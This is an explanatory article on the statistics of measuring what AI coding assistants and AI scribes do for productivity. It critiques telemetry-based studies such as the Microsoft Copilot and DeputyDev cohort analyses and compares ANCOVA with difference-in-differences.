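The logarithm of the PRs expected from engineer i in week t is the sum of the engineer's usual level (α), a level for that week (δ), and terms for hours spent in code editors, hours spent in web browsers, and that week's level of Copilot use. Low, Moderate and High each equal 1 in weeks of that kind and 0 otherwise, so their coefficients compare those weeks with zero-use weeks. Because the model uses logarithms, a coefficient β multiplies expected PRs by e^β. The coefficient for low use was 0.190, which corresponds to 21% more PRs (e^0.190 ≈ 1.21). Moderate use was associated with 39% more PRs and high use with 41% more. All three estimates hold coding and browser hours constant.

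With 413,732 engineer-weeks, the margins of error are only a few percentage points, but heavy and light weeks may still differ in other ways. Heilman and colleagues therefore ran seven checks, each addressing a different objection.

| Objection | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers may simply be keener on AI in some weeks | Replace coding use with use of Copilot in Word, Excel, Teams and similar programs | Almost no relationship with PRs, about +3% at most |
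| The whole team may be facing a deadline | Use teammates' PRs as the outcome | About +1% to +2% |
| Engineers may be writing more code and reviewing less | Use reviews given as the outcome | Reviews rise with Copilot use too |
| A productive spell may last several weeks | Add use in the previous week, or in the next | Previous week near zero, next week slightly negative |
| Engineers may split the same work into smaller PRs | Count PRs separately by number of files | Steepest rise for PRs with seven or more files: +11%, +47% and +70% |
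| Heavy weeks may contain more routine edits | Leave out PRs that touch only configuration or documentation files | +21%, +51% and +58% |
| The result may depend on how use is measured | Count days of use instead of interactions | +54% at four or more days a week |

The two placebo tests, listed first in the table, are the most persuasive. A general surge of interest in AI should have increased use of the office programs, and a team deadline should have raised teammates' output. The file counts also make it unlikely that engineers were just cutting their work into smaller pieces.

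The test with reviews counts against the idea that engineers were merely swapping reviewing for writing. But if Copilot mainly helps people write code, there is no obvious reason for them to review more of their colleagues' code in the same week. An energetic or uninterrupted week would raise both writing and reviewing. The timing test does not rule out such a week either, since it would detect a productive spell that lasted several weeks but not one confined to a single week.

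The result for low use is another reason for doubt. Copilot offers suggestions as a person types, and each one counts as an interaction, so 41 interactions in a week is very little. It is hard to believe that so little help produces 21% more PRs, half the gain found for the heaviest use. Much of the gain more likely appears because typing new code both triggers suggestions and leads to PRs, while reading code or tracing a fault in the same editor does neither. Use would then partly reflect the kind of work the engineer was doing.

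The zero-use weeks may also make a poor baseline, because they include every working week in which an engineer did no coding. The model adjusts for coding hours with a curve that steepens as hours rise, so going from 30 to 40 hours adds nearly twice as many PRs as going from 0 to 10. The study's own plot shows PRs levelling off instead. The model therefore probably predicts too many PRs for weeks with little or no coding, and some of the gap between predicted and actual PRs would appear as a benefit of using Copilot.

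### Controlling for something the tool changes

The model includes coding time because a busy week raises both Copilot use and output. But Copilot may also change coding time. Of the 62 AI users Sergeyuk and colleagues surveyed, 56.5% said AI had reduced their coding time and 14.5% said it had increased it. If Copilot does change coding time, holding that time constant removes part of Copilot's effect along with the effect of busy weeks, and the estimate measures only Copilot's effect on output for a given amount of coding time.

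Suppose a programmer normally codes for 20 hours a week and completes 5 PRs, at 4 hours each. An assistant cuts the time per PR to 3.2 hours. What happens to weekly output depends on what the programmer does with the time saved:

| With the assistant, the programmer | Coding hours | PRs | Change in weekly PRs | Change at equal coding hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes for as long as before | 20 | 6.25 | +25% | +25% |
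| Stops after the usual 5 PRs | 16 | 5 | None | +25% |
| Codes for longer than before | 24 | 7.5 | +50% | +25% |

The last column compares each week with a week with the same coding hours but no assistant. For example, in the second row, 16 hours without the assistant would have produced 4 PRs. A regression that controls for coding time estimates the figure in this column, which is 25% in every row. This is the gain per hour of coding, which Heilman and colleagues call an efficiency effect. A company that wants to know how many more PRs it will get needs the second-to-last column.

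Heilman and colleagues regard their estimate as a lower bound on the total gain in PRs, provided that engineers do not spend the time they save on work that produces no PRs. In the second row, the programmer spends the four hours saved on such work, so the gain in PRs is zero but the estimate is still 25%.

Leaving coding time out of the regression also introduces an error, because the tool's estimated effect then includes the extra output from weeks in which people worked more. Whether to include coding time depends on which error is likely to be larger. Hours in an editor are also becoming a worse measure of effort as agents do more of the work while the engineer does something else.

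### Command-line agents at Microsoft in 2026

Murphy-Hill and colleagues made a similar comparison for two newer tools, Copilot CLI and Claude Code, among Microsoft engineers who used either between January and April 2026. Their model has engineer and week fixed effects but no control for coding time, and it measures use in days per week. Engineers merged 15% more PRs in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five days or more. The researchers' separate estimate that adopters merged 24% more PRs than they otherwise would have comes from a comparison with non-adopters.

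The number of days a person uses a tool in a week depends partly on how many days they work, which also affects their output. For example, an engineer might use an agent every working day and merge one pull request a day, with or without its help. A week with two days of leave would have three days of use and three pull requests, and a full week would have five of each. Output would be 67% higher in the full week, although the agent made no difference. Week fixed effects adjust for holidays that everyone takes, but not for one person's leave, illness or training course. Heilman and colleagues describe days of use as largely a proxy for days spent coding, and they preferred to count interactions for their main result.

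The pattern of the gains fits this concern. Using agents on three days in a week, compared with none, is associated with a rise of 15%, and using them on five or more days is associated with a further 35 percentage points. Agents might become more useful with constant use, but weeks with five or more days of use are also full, uninterrupted working weeks, and some include weekend work. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat the result as an association because weeks of heavier use may contain easier tasks.

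They also compared the two agents, using only engineers who had used one and not the other. Engineers merged 24.9% more PRs in weeks when they used Copilot CLI at all than in weeks when they didn't, while for Claude Code the figure was 11.4%. Both confidence intervals extend about two percentage points either side of the estimate, so chance does not explain the gap. But the fixed effects control for differences between engineers only within each estimate. The gap between the estimates compares two groups of engineers, and Microsoft had given Claude Code to selected divisions and individuals, so the result is not a sound basis for choosing between the products. The Claude Code engineers may have used it for different work, or on fewer days in the weeks they used it. The researchers suggest that the gap could reflect a difference in tasks, or that Microsoft had adapted Copilot CLI, its own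 product, to the way its engineers work.

Another limit of fixed effects is that they remove only what stays constant, and new employees are still learning the job. People in their first year merge more PRs from month to month as they learn, so if their use of an agent also rises over time, the agent's estimated effect will include some of the effect of learning. Murphy-Hill and colleagues excluded anyone with less than six months at the company from their analysis by length of service. The estimated gain for the remaining first-year employees was still so large that the researchers advise caution about it.

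### Easier tasks and motivated weeks

Even a perfect record of hours would not show what people did in those hours. Heilman and colleagues name two threats that their checks cannot rule out: weeks of easier work, and bursts of motivation that do not lead to longer hours. Either could raise both tool use and the number of PRs.

The bias can be substantial. Suppose an engineer codes for the same number of hours every week and gets no benefit from an assistant. Half of the weeks bring easy tasks and yield 6 PRs each, and the other half bring hard tasks and yield 4. The engineer uses the assistant heavily in 80% of the easy weeks and 20% of the hard ones. Heavy-use weeks then average 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 PRs and light-use weeks 4.4, an apparent gain of 27%. If the shares are 90% and 10%, the apparent gain rises to 38%, close to Microsoft's figure for high use. Fixed effects do not remove the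 bias, because the same person worked both kinds of week. The same arithmetic applies if output is higher in some weeks because the engineer is rested and keen, rather than because the tasks are easy.

Such a strong link between easy work and use may be unrealistic, and engineers could instead use agents more when their work is hard. An engineer who is stuck may send an agent dozens of prompts and finish nothing that week, which would make the agent look worse than it is. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analyses a staff survey at the software company JetBrains, in which people often said they turned to agents for unfamiliar code or for tasks they would otherwise have put off.

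The same study compared 404 JetBrains engineers with themselves over five weeks in the summer of 2026. It measured use in tokens, the small units of text that AI models process and that companies pay for. In weeks when engineers used twice their usual number of tokens, they made about 10% more commits (interval roughly 2% to 25%). The tool could have helped them produce more, but busy weeks could also have created more work for the agent. In weeks with more commits, engineers made more calls to the agent, and each call was about the same size as usual. Agarwal and colleagues therefore treat their figures as associations.

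Studies of AI scribes give more direct evidence that use depends on the task. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes an emergency department where physicians used a scribe in 11.2% of eligible visits, mostly for patients who were less seriously ill and didn't need an interpreter. Physicians spent 28% less time on documentation during the shift for those visits, but the visits would probably have needed shorter notes anyway. Comparing each physician's visits with and without the scribe would not remove this bias, since the same physician sees both kinds of patient. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared clinicians with themselves across 14 emergency departments and found no evidence that they spent less time editing each note.

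A children's cancer and blood clinic had the opposite pattern in its unadjusted results. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes in Pediatric Hematology—Oncology* reports that clinicians finished 9.4% of notes on the same day when they used a scribe and 34.2% when they did not. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the clinician, the length of the appointment and the time of day, though the remaining uncertainty was wide. They could make this adjustment because the clinic recorded appointment length, which is a reasonable guide to how complicated a visit will be. Heilman and colleagues had little more than the number and type of files in each PR to judge how hard a week's programming was.

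## Heavy users compared with light users

When almost everyone has the tool, an evaluator can still compare the heaviest users with the lightest. Differences between people can then affect the result, whereas comparing each worker only with their own record removes those differences.

The procedure is simple. Telemetry counts each worker's requests, accepted suggestions or days of use over some months after the rollout. The evaluator ranks workers by that count, picks out the two ends of the ranking, such as the top and bottom tenth, and calculates

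cohort gap = % change in heavy users' output − % change in light users' output.

This is difference-in-differences with the light users as the comparison group.

Firms like the method because the logs already exist and nobody has to go without the tool. The result also suggests a policy of getting everyone to use the tool as much as the top group does. Many firms track how much people use a tool anyway. Merlino, Blue and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, describe how the Cleveland Clinic gave an AI scribe to its outpatient clinicians. Of the 5,748 who attended training, 84% used the scribe at least once. The clinic and the scribe's vendor, whose staff wrote the article together, preferred a stricter measure, the share of eligible visits in which a clinician used the scribe, which they call "directly tied to realizing value at scale". After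 a year, this share was 70% among "established users", who had used the scribe at least 50 times. That figure leaves out anyone who tried the scribe and soon gave up, which is a problem with defining groups by later behaviour.

### The DeputyDev cohorts

The online pharmacy Tata 1mg used this method to evaluate DeputyDev, its in-house assistant. *Intuition to Evidence* compares the lines of code that two groups of 30 engineers shipped before and after the code generator arrived in March 2025:

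| | January–March 2025 | May–July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 heaviest users | 168,676 | 272,191 | +61% |
| 30 lightest users | 253,332 | 224,282 | −11% |

The study calls the 72.7-percentage-point gap "a robust treatment effect" and argues that differences in ability, time trends and team effects cannot explain it. Its own figures give several reasons to doubt this.

At baseline, light users shipped 50% more code than heavy users. *Intuition to Evidence* describes the cohorts as matched on earlier productivity, but shipped code is the measure that matters here. The paper also dismisses selection bias on the ground, correct in itself, that heavy users were not the better performers at baseline, but an unusually low start can bias the result as much as a high one.

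Part of the gap of 84,656 lines may have been temporary. Perhaps the light users spent the winter finishing a large release, which inflated their baseline and left them no time to try a new tool. If half the gap was temporary and disappeared by the summer, with each group moving 21,164 lines towards the other, regression to the mean alone would raise the heavy users' figure by 12.5% and lower the light users' by about 8%. That would account for 21 of the 72.7 points and for most of the light users' decline. The true share could be larger or smaller than half. Tata 1mg had records going back to September 2024, which could have shown whether the light users' lead was long-standing, but the cohort comparison uses only three months of them.

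It is also unclear how the company chose the 60 engineers. *Intuition to Evidence* defines heavy users both as those above the 75th percentile of use and as the top 10%, and light users both as those below the 25th percentile and as the bottom 10%. In a staff of 300, a quarter is 75 people and a tenth is 30. If the company picked 30 people from each quarter, its other criteria would have helped determine which ones. Heavy users had to have kept up their use for the whole period, while light users had "inconsistent or declining usage". An engineer who moved in June to a project with little coding could therefore easily count as a light user but not as a heavy one. Under either definition, the comparison leaves out the other 240 engineers, 80% of the staff.

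A breakdown by seniority shows gains of 77% for junior engineers and 45% for the two higher grades, and the study presents the total, 60.1%, as the overall increase in code shipped. But the table's total for the baseline period is 167,047 lines, less than the 30 lightest users shipped on their own, so the table cannot cover the whole staff. It almost certainly covers only the heavy users, because its totals for both periods are within 2% of theirs. Elsewhere, the study puts the company-wide increase at 28%. The most senior grade shipped 7,490 lines in the baseline period, when the average heavy user shipped about 5,600, so the result for senior engineers may be based on one or two people.

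The heavy users' later total includes about 150,000 lines that DeputyDev wrote. They wrote the other 122,000 or so themselves, 28% less than they had shipped before, so the AI-written code partly replaced their own. If the tool takes 1.5 lines to do what an engineer would do in one, its 150,000 lines are equivalent to 100,000 of an engineer's, and the heavy users' gain shrinks from 61% to 32%. These lines are still the best evidence in the study that the tool contributed something. The gain would disappear only if DeputyDev wrote more than three lines for every one an engineer would have needed.

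### When output drives use

An evaluator who groups workers by how much they used a tool after its rollout risks reverse causation, because workers' output may affect how much they use the tool. A programmer with more code to write has more occasions to ask an assistant for help, whether or not the help is useful.

Consider an invented company where every engineer completes 10 PRs a month before the rollout. Each PR then leads to five requests to an assistant that saves no time at all. In the following months, managers give some engineers more coding work and others less:

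| Work after the rollout | PRs before | PRs after | Requests a month | Change in PRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large new project | 10 | 14 | 70 | +40% |
| Much as before | 10 | 10 | 50 | None |
| Mostly planning and meetings | 10 | 6 | 30 | −40% |

The engineers on the new project become the heavy users, and those in meetings become the light users. The gap between the two groups is 80 points, larger than DeputyDev's, even though the tool has no effect. The groups have identical baselines, training and access to the tool, so none of the checks listed in *Intuition to Evidence* would reveal a problem.

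The light users' decline at Tata 1mg looks like a sign of something similar. Together, those 30 people shipped fewer than 200 lines of AI-written code, so the generator is very unlikely to have reduced their output directly. It may have done so indirectly, for example if they spent more time reviewing the heavy users' extra code. If not, something else about their work changed, and an opposite change could have raised the heavy users' output.

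Light users also use the tool, so comparing heavy users with them can understate its effect on heavy users. If light use raises output by 10% and heavy use raises it by 30%, even an unbiased comparison shows a difference of only 20 points. At Tata 1mg, the light users barely used the generator, so this error is small for that part of DeputyDev. But both cohorts had to have engaged with the AI reviewer's comments on more than 80% of their PRs, so the comparison leaves out any benefit from AI review that the two groups shared.

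Motivation can also raise both use and output, just as it can raise both adoption and output. *Intuition to Evidence* reports that a survey found no significant difference in motivation between the cohorts, but gives neither the questions nor the results. About three quarters of the engineers answered, which suggests about 23 respondents in each cohort. A survey that small would miss a moderate difference, of half a standard deviation, more than half the time. The company also ran the survey in July, when using the tool could already have changed people's motivation.

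### Faithful takers of a placebo

Medicine has a famous demonstration of how misleading such comparisons can be. The Coronary Drug Project was a randomised trial of several drugs in men who had survived a heart attack. One was clofibrate, which lowers cholesterol. Some patients in every group took nearly all of their pills and others did not. In 1980 the trial's researchers published death rates over five years for the two kinds of patient, which James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* reproduces:

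| | Took at least 80% of their pills | Took fewer | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% | 18.2% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% | 19.4% |

The randomised comparison, in the last column, showed no significant benefit from clofibrate. But patients who took clofibrate faithfully had a death rate more than a third lower than those who did not, which could be mistaken for an effect of the drug. The gap was even wider among patients given a placebo. A later trial of aspirin found the same pattern, with death rates of 5.1% among patients who took their placebo reliably and 22.0% among those who did not.

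If a company had evaluated clofibrate by comparing heavy users with light users, it would have found a large benefit. Adjusting for patients' characteristics would not have corrected this error at the time, because the trial's researchers adjusted for 40 of them and the gap between the two groups hardly narrowed.

Later work gives some reason for optimism about adjustment. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, reanalysed the placebo group with modern methods. They adjusted for 39 characteristics measured at the start, including how reliably each man had taken his pills during a trial run, and then for changes in health and habits recorded every four months. In their main analysis, the unadjusted difference in death rates between men who always took their pills and men who never did was 9.6 percentage points. It fell to 1.5 points after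 adjusting for the starting characteristics and to almost zero after adding the later changes. The interval around the final estimate extends more than 12 points on either side, so a gap could remain, but their other models also gave small differences, of 4.5 points at most.

The reanalysis suggests that much of the gap came from differences doctors had recorded, such as illness, rather than from an unexplained trait of faithful patients. The equivalent records for a programmer would cover monthly changes in workload, project and hours, as well as past use of similar tools. Few companies have data on their engineers' work as detailed as the trial's data on its patients' health.

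An employer can adapt the placebo test that Heilman and colleagues ran with the AI features in office programs by comparing people instead of weeks. If the programmers who use those features most also come to produce more pull requests than their colleagues, heavy and light users of the coding assistant differ in more than how much they use it.

### Usage tiers under a productivity target

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the study of a company that had ordered its developers to double their output, also groups developers by how much they used AI, but more carefully. It compares each tier of users with 113 developers who never adopted a tool. The regressions include fixed effects for developer and month, and measure output relative to the month before each developer first used AI.

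| Tier, by use after adoption | Monthly PRs in the first nine months | Before adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy (top quarter) | About three times as many | Unstable |
| Average | 5% to 26% more | No detectable difference from never-adopters |
| Light | No gain | No detectable difference from never-adopters |

A threefold increase would be extraordinary if AI had caused all of it, and its size depends heavily on the choice of reference month. Before adoption, heavy users' output relative to that of never-adopters ranged from about half to 1.8 times its level in the reference month. Measured from their best earlier month, the threefold gain becomes about 1.7-fold, and measured from their worst it becomes sixfold. Their output was not climbing steadily before adoption, which counts against the gain being part of an existing upward trend, but it varied too much to be a good basis for predicting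 what they would have done without AI.

The researchers do not treat the differences between tiers as causal effects. They assigned developers to tiers by use after adoption, so they note that "heavy use may result from high productivity as much as cause it" and call the curves descriptive. This caution is correct, and it applies at least as strongly to the DeputyDev cohorts, which have no non-adopters for comparison.

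The researchers also treat another result from the same company as an association. They tested whether the gain followed the amount of AI-written code a developer had accumulated or the number of months since the developer had started. The amount of code predicted output better, and a linear trend in months was not a significant predictor. One explanation is that developers benefit from practice rather than from time alone. But reverse causation would produce the same pattern, because more productive developers accumulate AI-written code faster, while months pass at the same rate for everyone. The researchers counted only code accumulated up to the previous month, so a busy April could not inflate April's measure of use, but a developer who was busy in March is often still busy in April.

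### What a rising dose-response can show

Defenders of comparing heavy and light users can point out that scientists have long treated a dose-response relationship, in which larger doses go with larger effects, as a sign of causation. Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, quote the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who argued in 1965 that the case against cigarettes was much stronger because deaths from lung cancer rose with the number smoked each day.

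If output rises most among the heaviest users of an AI tool, that is some evidence that the tool caused the rise. It makes other explanations less likely, such as a change in the company's review procedures in the month of the rollout. That change might raise everyone's output, but there would be no particular reason for it to raise the heaviest users' output most. The absence of a gradient would also be informative, since a tool that greatly speeds up coding should normally help people who use it constantly more than people who rarely open it.

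But a gradient cannot rule out reverse causation or motivation, because both predict a gradient too. The invented company illustrates reverse causation. The Coronary Drug Project illustrates motivation, since it found better survival among people who took more of a placebo. Hill's evidence was stronger against reverse causation because lung cancer does not make people take up heavy smoking years before it appears, whereas a heavy workload can immediately lead a programmer to send more requests to an assistant.

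Even without these problems, heavy and light users may benefit differently from the same amount of use. Suppose that both groups would have changed equally without the tool, so ordinary parallel trends holds. The difference between their changes in output is then the effect of heavy use on heavy users minus the effect of light use on light users. Callaway and colleagues show that this contains two parts:

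difference = (effect on heavy users of using the tool heavily instead of lightly) + (effect of light use on heavy users − effect of light use on light users).

The first part is the gain that heavy users get from their extra use. The second is a form of selection bias, and it is zero only if light use would have helped both groups equally. Invented figures show how much it can matter:

| Extra PRs a week from | Light use | Heavy use |
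|---|---|---|
| People who became heavy users | 2 | 3 |
| People who became light users | 0.5 | 1 |

The evaluator observes a gain of 3 PRs among heavy users and 0.5 among light users, a difference of 2.5. But using the tool heavily rather than lightly adds only 1 PR for the heavy users and would add only 0.5 for the light users. A manager who persuaded light users to use the tool heavily would therefore get 0.5 extra PRs from each of them, not 2.5.

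An evaluator can attribute the difference to heavier use only by assuming what Callaway and colleagues call strong parallel trends. Under this assumption, heavy and light users would on average have changed by the same amount at every level of use, including none. Records from before the rollout cannot test this because nobody was using the tool yet. They can show whether the groups moved together without the tool, but not how each would have responded to it. This is a serious limitation for AI tools, because people who find a tool helpful have an obvious reason to use it more.

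A company with enough non-adopters can avoid the stronger assumption by comparing heavy users with them. This comparison requires only ordinary parallel trends, but it estimates the effect of heavy use only on the people who chose it. The comparison of usage tiers at the company with the doubling target is of this kind. Ordinary parallel trends also fails if the people the evaluator classifies as heavy users are those whose workload grew after the rollout. Even if it holds, the difference between the threefold gain and the 5% to 26% gain would not show how much average users could gain by using AI more.

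Some evaluators replace the cohorts with a regression that estimates one number, such as the extra PRs for every 100 requests. The regression uses everyone's data, including the 240 engineers the DeputyDev comparison ignored, but it still requires strong parallel trends. Callaway and colleagues also show that such a regression typically gives most weight to levels of use near the average. If a tool helps only heavy users, the estimate may describe the overall effect badly.

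### Better ways to form the groups

The mechanical link between workload and use is the easiest fault to reduce. An evaluator can measure use per opportunity instead of in total, for example as requests per PR or as the share of eligible visits, which the Cleveland Clinic used. At the invented company every engineer made five requests per PR, so by this measure they would all rely on the tool equally and there would be no cohorts to compare. The measure does not correct for differences in motivation, or for people choosing the tool for easier work.

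Another safeguard is to form the groups from use in earlier months and measure output in later months. If use in the first two months determines who counts as a heavy user, a project that arrives in the fifth month cannot affect the grouping, although a project that lasts all year still can.

Tata 1mg could also have run a placebo test on its old records by comparing the same 60 engineers' output in September to November 2024 with their output in December to February, before the code generator existed. If output changed by different amounts in the two cohorts, that would show they were already moving apart or together for other reasons. The test would miss workload changes that began after the rollout, which are the main risk when engineers are grouped by their later use of the tool.

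Evaluators can deal with that danger by forming the groups entirely from data that existed before the rollout. They use each worker's earlier role, type of work and habits to predict how much that worker will use the tool, then compare people with high and low predicted use, regardless of actual use. At Tata 1mg, interface and front-end work was the largest category of use, at 25%, so the share of front-end code in an engineer's 2024 output might have been a reasonable predictor. Economists have used the same approach to study changes that reach everybody. Callaway and colleagues describe a 1992 study of an increase in the American minimum wage, in which David Card grouped states by the share of teenagers who had been earning less than the new minimum before the increase.

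The gap between predicted groups will usually be smaller than the gap between actual heavy and light users, because some people with high predicted use never use the tool much. Suppose output rises by 15% in the group with high predicted use and by 9% in the other, and that half of the first group and a fifth of the second become heavy users. Dividing the 6-point difference in output growth by the 30-point difference in heavy use gives a gain of about 20% for each additional heavy user, provided that lighter use has no effect and nothing else made the groups' output diverge. A redesign of the company's app that spring would violate the second condition, since it would create front-end work with or without an assistant. The evaluator can at least check whether front-end and other engineers' output moved together in the months before the rollout, and look for projects that started after it.

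## Adjusting for each worker's starting point with ANCOVA

Before Tata 1mg introduced a code generator, the workers who became light users were shipping more code than those who became heavy users. Difference-in-differences subtracts that entire baseline gap from the later one, which assumes the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. If part of the gap was temporary, this subtracts too much. Analysis of covariance (ANCOVA) uses the records to estimate how much of a worker's starting position usually persists, and subtracts only that part.

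### The model

ANCOVA fits one equation to all the workers, each of whom supplies a baseline figure and a later one:

later output = a + effect × adopter + b × baseline output + error.

"Adopter" is 1 for workers who took up the tool and 0 for the rest. The intercept, a, is the predicted later output for a non-adopter whose baseline output was zero. The slope, b, is the increase in predicted later output for each additional unit of baseline output among workers in the same group. The error is whatever else moves a worker's later output above or below the prediction. The effect is the predicted difference in later output between an adopter and a non-adopter with the same baseline output.

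Least squares, the usual way of fitting the equation, makes the errors average zero within each group. The group averages therefore obey the equation exactly:

adopters' later average = a + effect + b × adopters' baseline average

non-adopters' later average = a + b × non-adopters' baseline average.

Subtracting one line from the other gives

effect = later gap − b × baseline gap.

The ANCOVA estimate equals the later gap between adopters and non-adopters minus b times their baseline gap, where b is the slope on the baseline. Ding and Li (2019) point out in *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment* that this is arithmetic and holds whether or not the model is true. Setting b to 0 ignores the baseline and gives the plain later comparison, while setting it to 1 gives difference-in-differences. At the invented company, adopters led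 by 3 PRs a week before the assistant and 4 after it. A slope of 0.7 therefore gives an effect of 4 − 0.7 × 3 = 1.9 PRs a week.

DeputyDev's published totals show how much the estimate can depend on b. Heavy users shipped an average of 5,623 lines each in the baseline quarter and 9,073 in the later one, while light users went from 8,444 to 7,476. The gap (heavy users' average minus light users') was −2,822 lines at baseline and +1,597 in the later quarter.

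| Slope b | Calculation | Estimated effect per heavy user | As a share of what they would otherwise have shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,597 − 0 | 1,597 lines | 21% |
| 0.5 | 1,597 + 1,411 | 3,008 lines | 50% |
| 1 | 1,597 + 2,822 | 4,419 lines | 95% |

The same four averages can give effects that differ by a factor of nearly three, depending on the slope b. Only the individual engineers' records could narrow that range, because b depends on how well each engineer's baseline predicts their later output. *Intuition to Evidence* lists ANCOVA among its methods, with earlier productivity as the covariate, but reports neither b nor an adjusted estimate.

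The equation gives both groups the same slope, which may be wrong if the tool helps weaker workers most, flattening the slope among adopters. An evaluator can avoid this by fitting the line to non-adopters alone and using it to predict what adopters would have produced without the tool. The prediction is unreliable if few non-adopters started at the adopters' level, since it then relies on extending a straight line beyond the data.

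### Lord's paradox

It has been well known since *A Paradox in the Interpretation of Group Comparisons* (Lord, 1967) that ANCOVA and difference-in-differences can give different results on the same data. The paper describes an imaginary university that wanted to know how its dining-hall food affected students' weight, and whether the effect differed by sex. The university weighed everyone in September and again in June. One statistician found that the average weight had not changed for either girls or boys, and concluded that there was no sign of any effect. Another ran an ANCOVA on the same data and found that boys gained significantly more than girls who had started at the same weight.

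Both calculations are correct. Suppose boys average 70 kg and girls 60 kg in both months, and the slope is 0.7 within each sex. Change scores (each person's later figure minus their earlier one) average zero for both sexes, so they show no difference. ANCOVA gives 10 − 0.7 × 10 = 3 kg, which is the expected later difference between a boy and a girl who start at the same weight. If both weigh 65 kg in September, the boy is light for a boy and will probably move up towards 70, to an expected 66.5 kg. The girl is heavy for a girl and will probably move down towards 60, to an expected 63.5 kg.

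Lord concluded that no statistical procedure could reliably adjust for preexisting differences between groups. Pearl (2016), in *Lord's Paradox Revisited*, thinks this is too pessimistic, because researchers can identify the right method once they specify what causes what. Pearl discusses a later version of the story in which students choose between two dining rooms, and heavier students tend to prefer one. Starting weight then affects both room choice and final weight, so the comparison has to adjust for it. The statistician who used ANCOVA is right, provided that nothing else affects both room choice and final weight.

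Researchers disagree about which method should be the default. Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2023), in *Lord's 'paradox' explained*, would reserve change scores for cases where something unrelated to people's outcomes determines who is exposed. Kim and Steiner (2021), in *Gain Scores Revisited*, defend change scores as a workable way to estimate causal effects, because subtracting the baseline can cancel a bias that adjustment would have to block. For workplace tools, the better method depends on why people adopted them.

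### Precision in a trial, bias in company records

If a company assigns an assistant at random, the baseline gap is zero on average, and multiplying zero by any b leaves zero. Every choice of b then aims at the same answer. A particular trial will still have some baseline gap by chance, and b determines how much of that noise gets into the estimate. When output varies equally in both periods and r is the correlation between them, the variance of the estimate is proportional to

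- 1 for the later comparison alone,
- 2(1 − r) for change scores,
- 1 − r² for ANCOVA.

If the correlation between baseline and outcome is 0.7, a trial that needs 100 people when it ignores the baseline needs 60 with change scores and 51 with ANCOVA. If the correlation is 0.4, the same trial needs 120 with change scores and 84 with ANCOVA, so subtracting the baseline is worse than ignoring it. This is why most statisticians favour an adjusted analysis in trials, as *Bias, precision and statistical power of analysis of covariance* notes.

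When workers choose whether to use the tool, the baseline gap may not be zero, and it will not disappear as the sample grows. Neither will the error that a wrong b adds to the estimate. With 10,000 engineers who adopted the tool the way Tata 1mg's did, the estimate would depend on b as much as it does with 60.

### Adoption that follows the score, and adoption that follows a trait

ANCOVA is right if adoption depends only on the measured baseline and chance. Change scores are right if adoption depends on a stable trait that affects output equally in both periods. An invented example, in which the tool has no effect, shows what happens when an evaluator uses the wrong method. In both rows, adopters completed 4 fewer PRs than non-adopters in the baseline month, and the slope within each group is 0.7.

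| Who adopts | Later gap | ANCOVA | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with low counts last month, chosen by a manager from a list | −2.8 | 0 | +1.2 |
| A team whose work always comes in fewer, larger PRs | −4 | −1.2 | 0 |

Regression to the mean removes 30% of the shortfall among the people on the manager's list, and difference-in-differences counts that recovery as an effect of the tool. The team with larger PRs has no shortfall to recover from, but ANCOVA still predicts that its members will move towards everyone else's average, so the tool looks harmful when they don't. *ANCOVA Versus CHANGE From Baseline in Nonrandomized Studies* (van Breukelen, 2013) confirms the general rule that ANCOVA is preferable when assignment is random or based on the earlier score, and questionable when the groups already existed.

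In practice an evaluator sees only the two gaps. A baseline gap of −4 and a later gap of −2.8 could mean that a useless tool went to people coming off a bad month, or that a tool that added 1.2 PRs went to the team with larger PRs. Knowing how the company handed out the tool and checking older records to see how long the gap had existed would help to decide between these explanations, but may not settle the question. *Double Machine Learning for Panel Data* (2026), which studies bank regulation, reports a smaller estimate after adjusting for earlier growth, but the available earlier comparisons could not show whether the adjustment had removed a bias or introduced one.

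### When the two estimates bracket the truth

An evaluator who cannot choose between the methods can report both. Ding and Li show that if either method's assumption holds, the true effect on adopters lies between the two estimates or equals one of them. Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends. ANCOVA assumes that adopters and non-adopters with the same baseline would have had the same distribution of later outcomes without the tool, which Ding and Li call ignorability.

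Two further conditions determine which estimate is higher, and an evaluator can check both using company records. First, among non-adopters, each extra unit of baseline output must predict less than one extra unit of later output, at every baseline level. Second, either adopters or non-adopters must start lower, meaning that for any level of baseline output, the share of workers at or below it is at least as large in that group as in the other. Difference-in-differences then gives the higher estimate if adopters start lower, and ANCOVA does if they start higher.

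Difference-in-differences and ANCOVA can give very different estimates. Ding and Li reanalysed a well-known study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage in 1992, and neighbouring Pennsylvania, which did not. New Jersey's restaurants started with about 3 fewer full-time-equivalent staff each than Pennsylvania's. The difference-in-differences estimate is that the increase added 2.4 staff per restaurant. The ANCOVA estimate is 0.3 if the slope is estimated from Pennsylvania alone (b = 0.29), or 0.9 if it is estimated from both states (b = 0.48). But in their analysis of German votes after the 2002 floods, the slope was almost exactly 1, and every version put the governing party's gain at about 7.1 or 7.2 percentage points. Reporting b lets readers see how much the choice of method matters.

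Evidence from job training suggests that the true effect sometimes falls inside the range. Park and Sasaki (2024), in *Matching ≤ Hybrid ≤ Difference in Differences*, compared non-randomised estimates from two earlier studies with results from randomised programmes. Methods that compared trainees with people who had similar past earnings underestimated the effect, while difference-in-differences overestimated it.

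Adjusting for the baseline is not always the cautious option. Trainees usually start with low earnings, but people who take up AI tools often start ahead, and ANCOVA then gives the larger estimate. At the invented company, it gives 1.9 PRs, while difference-in-differences gives 1.

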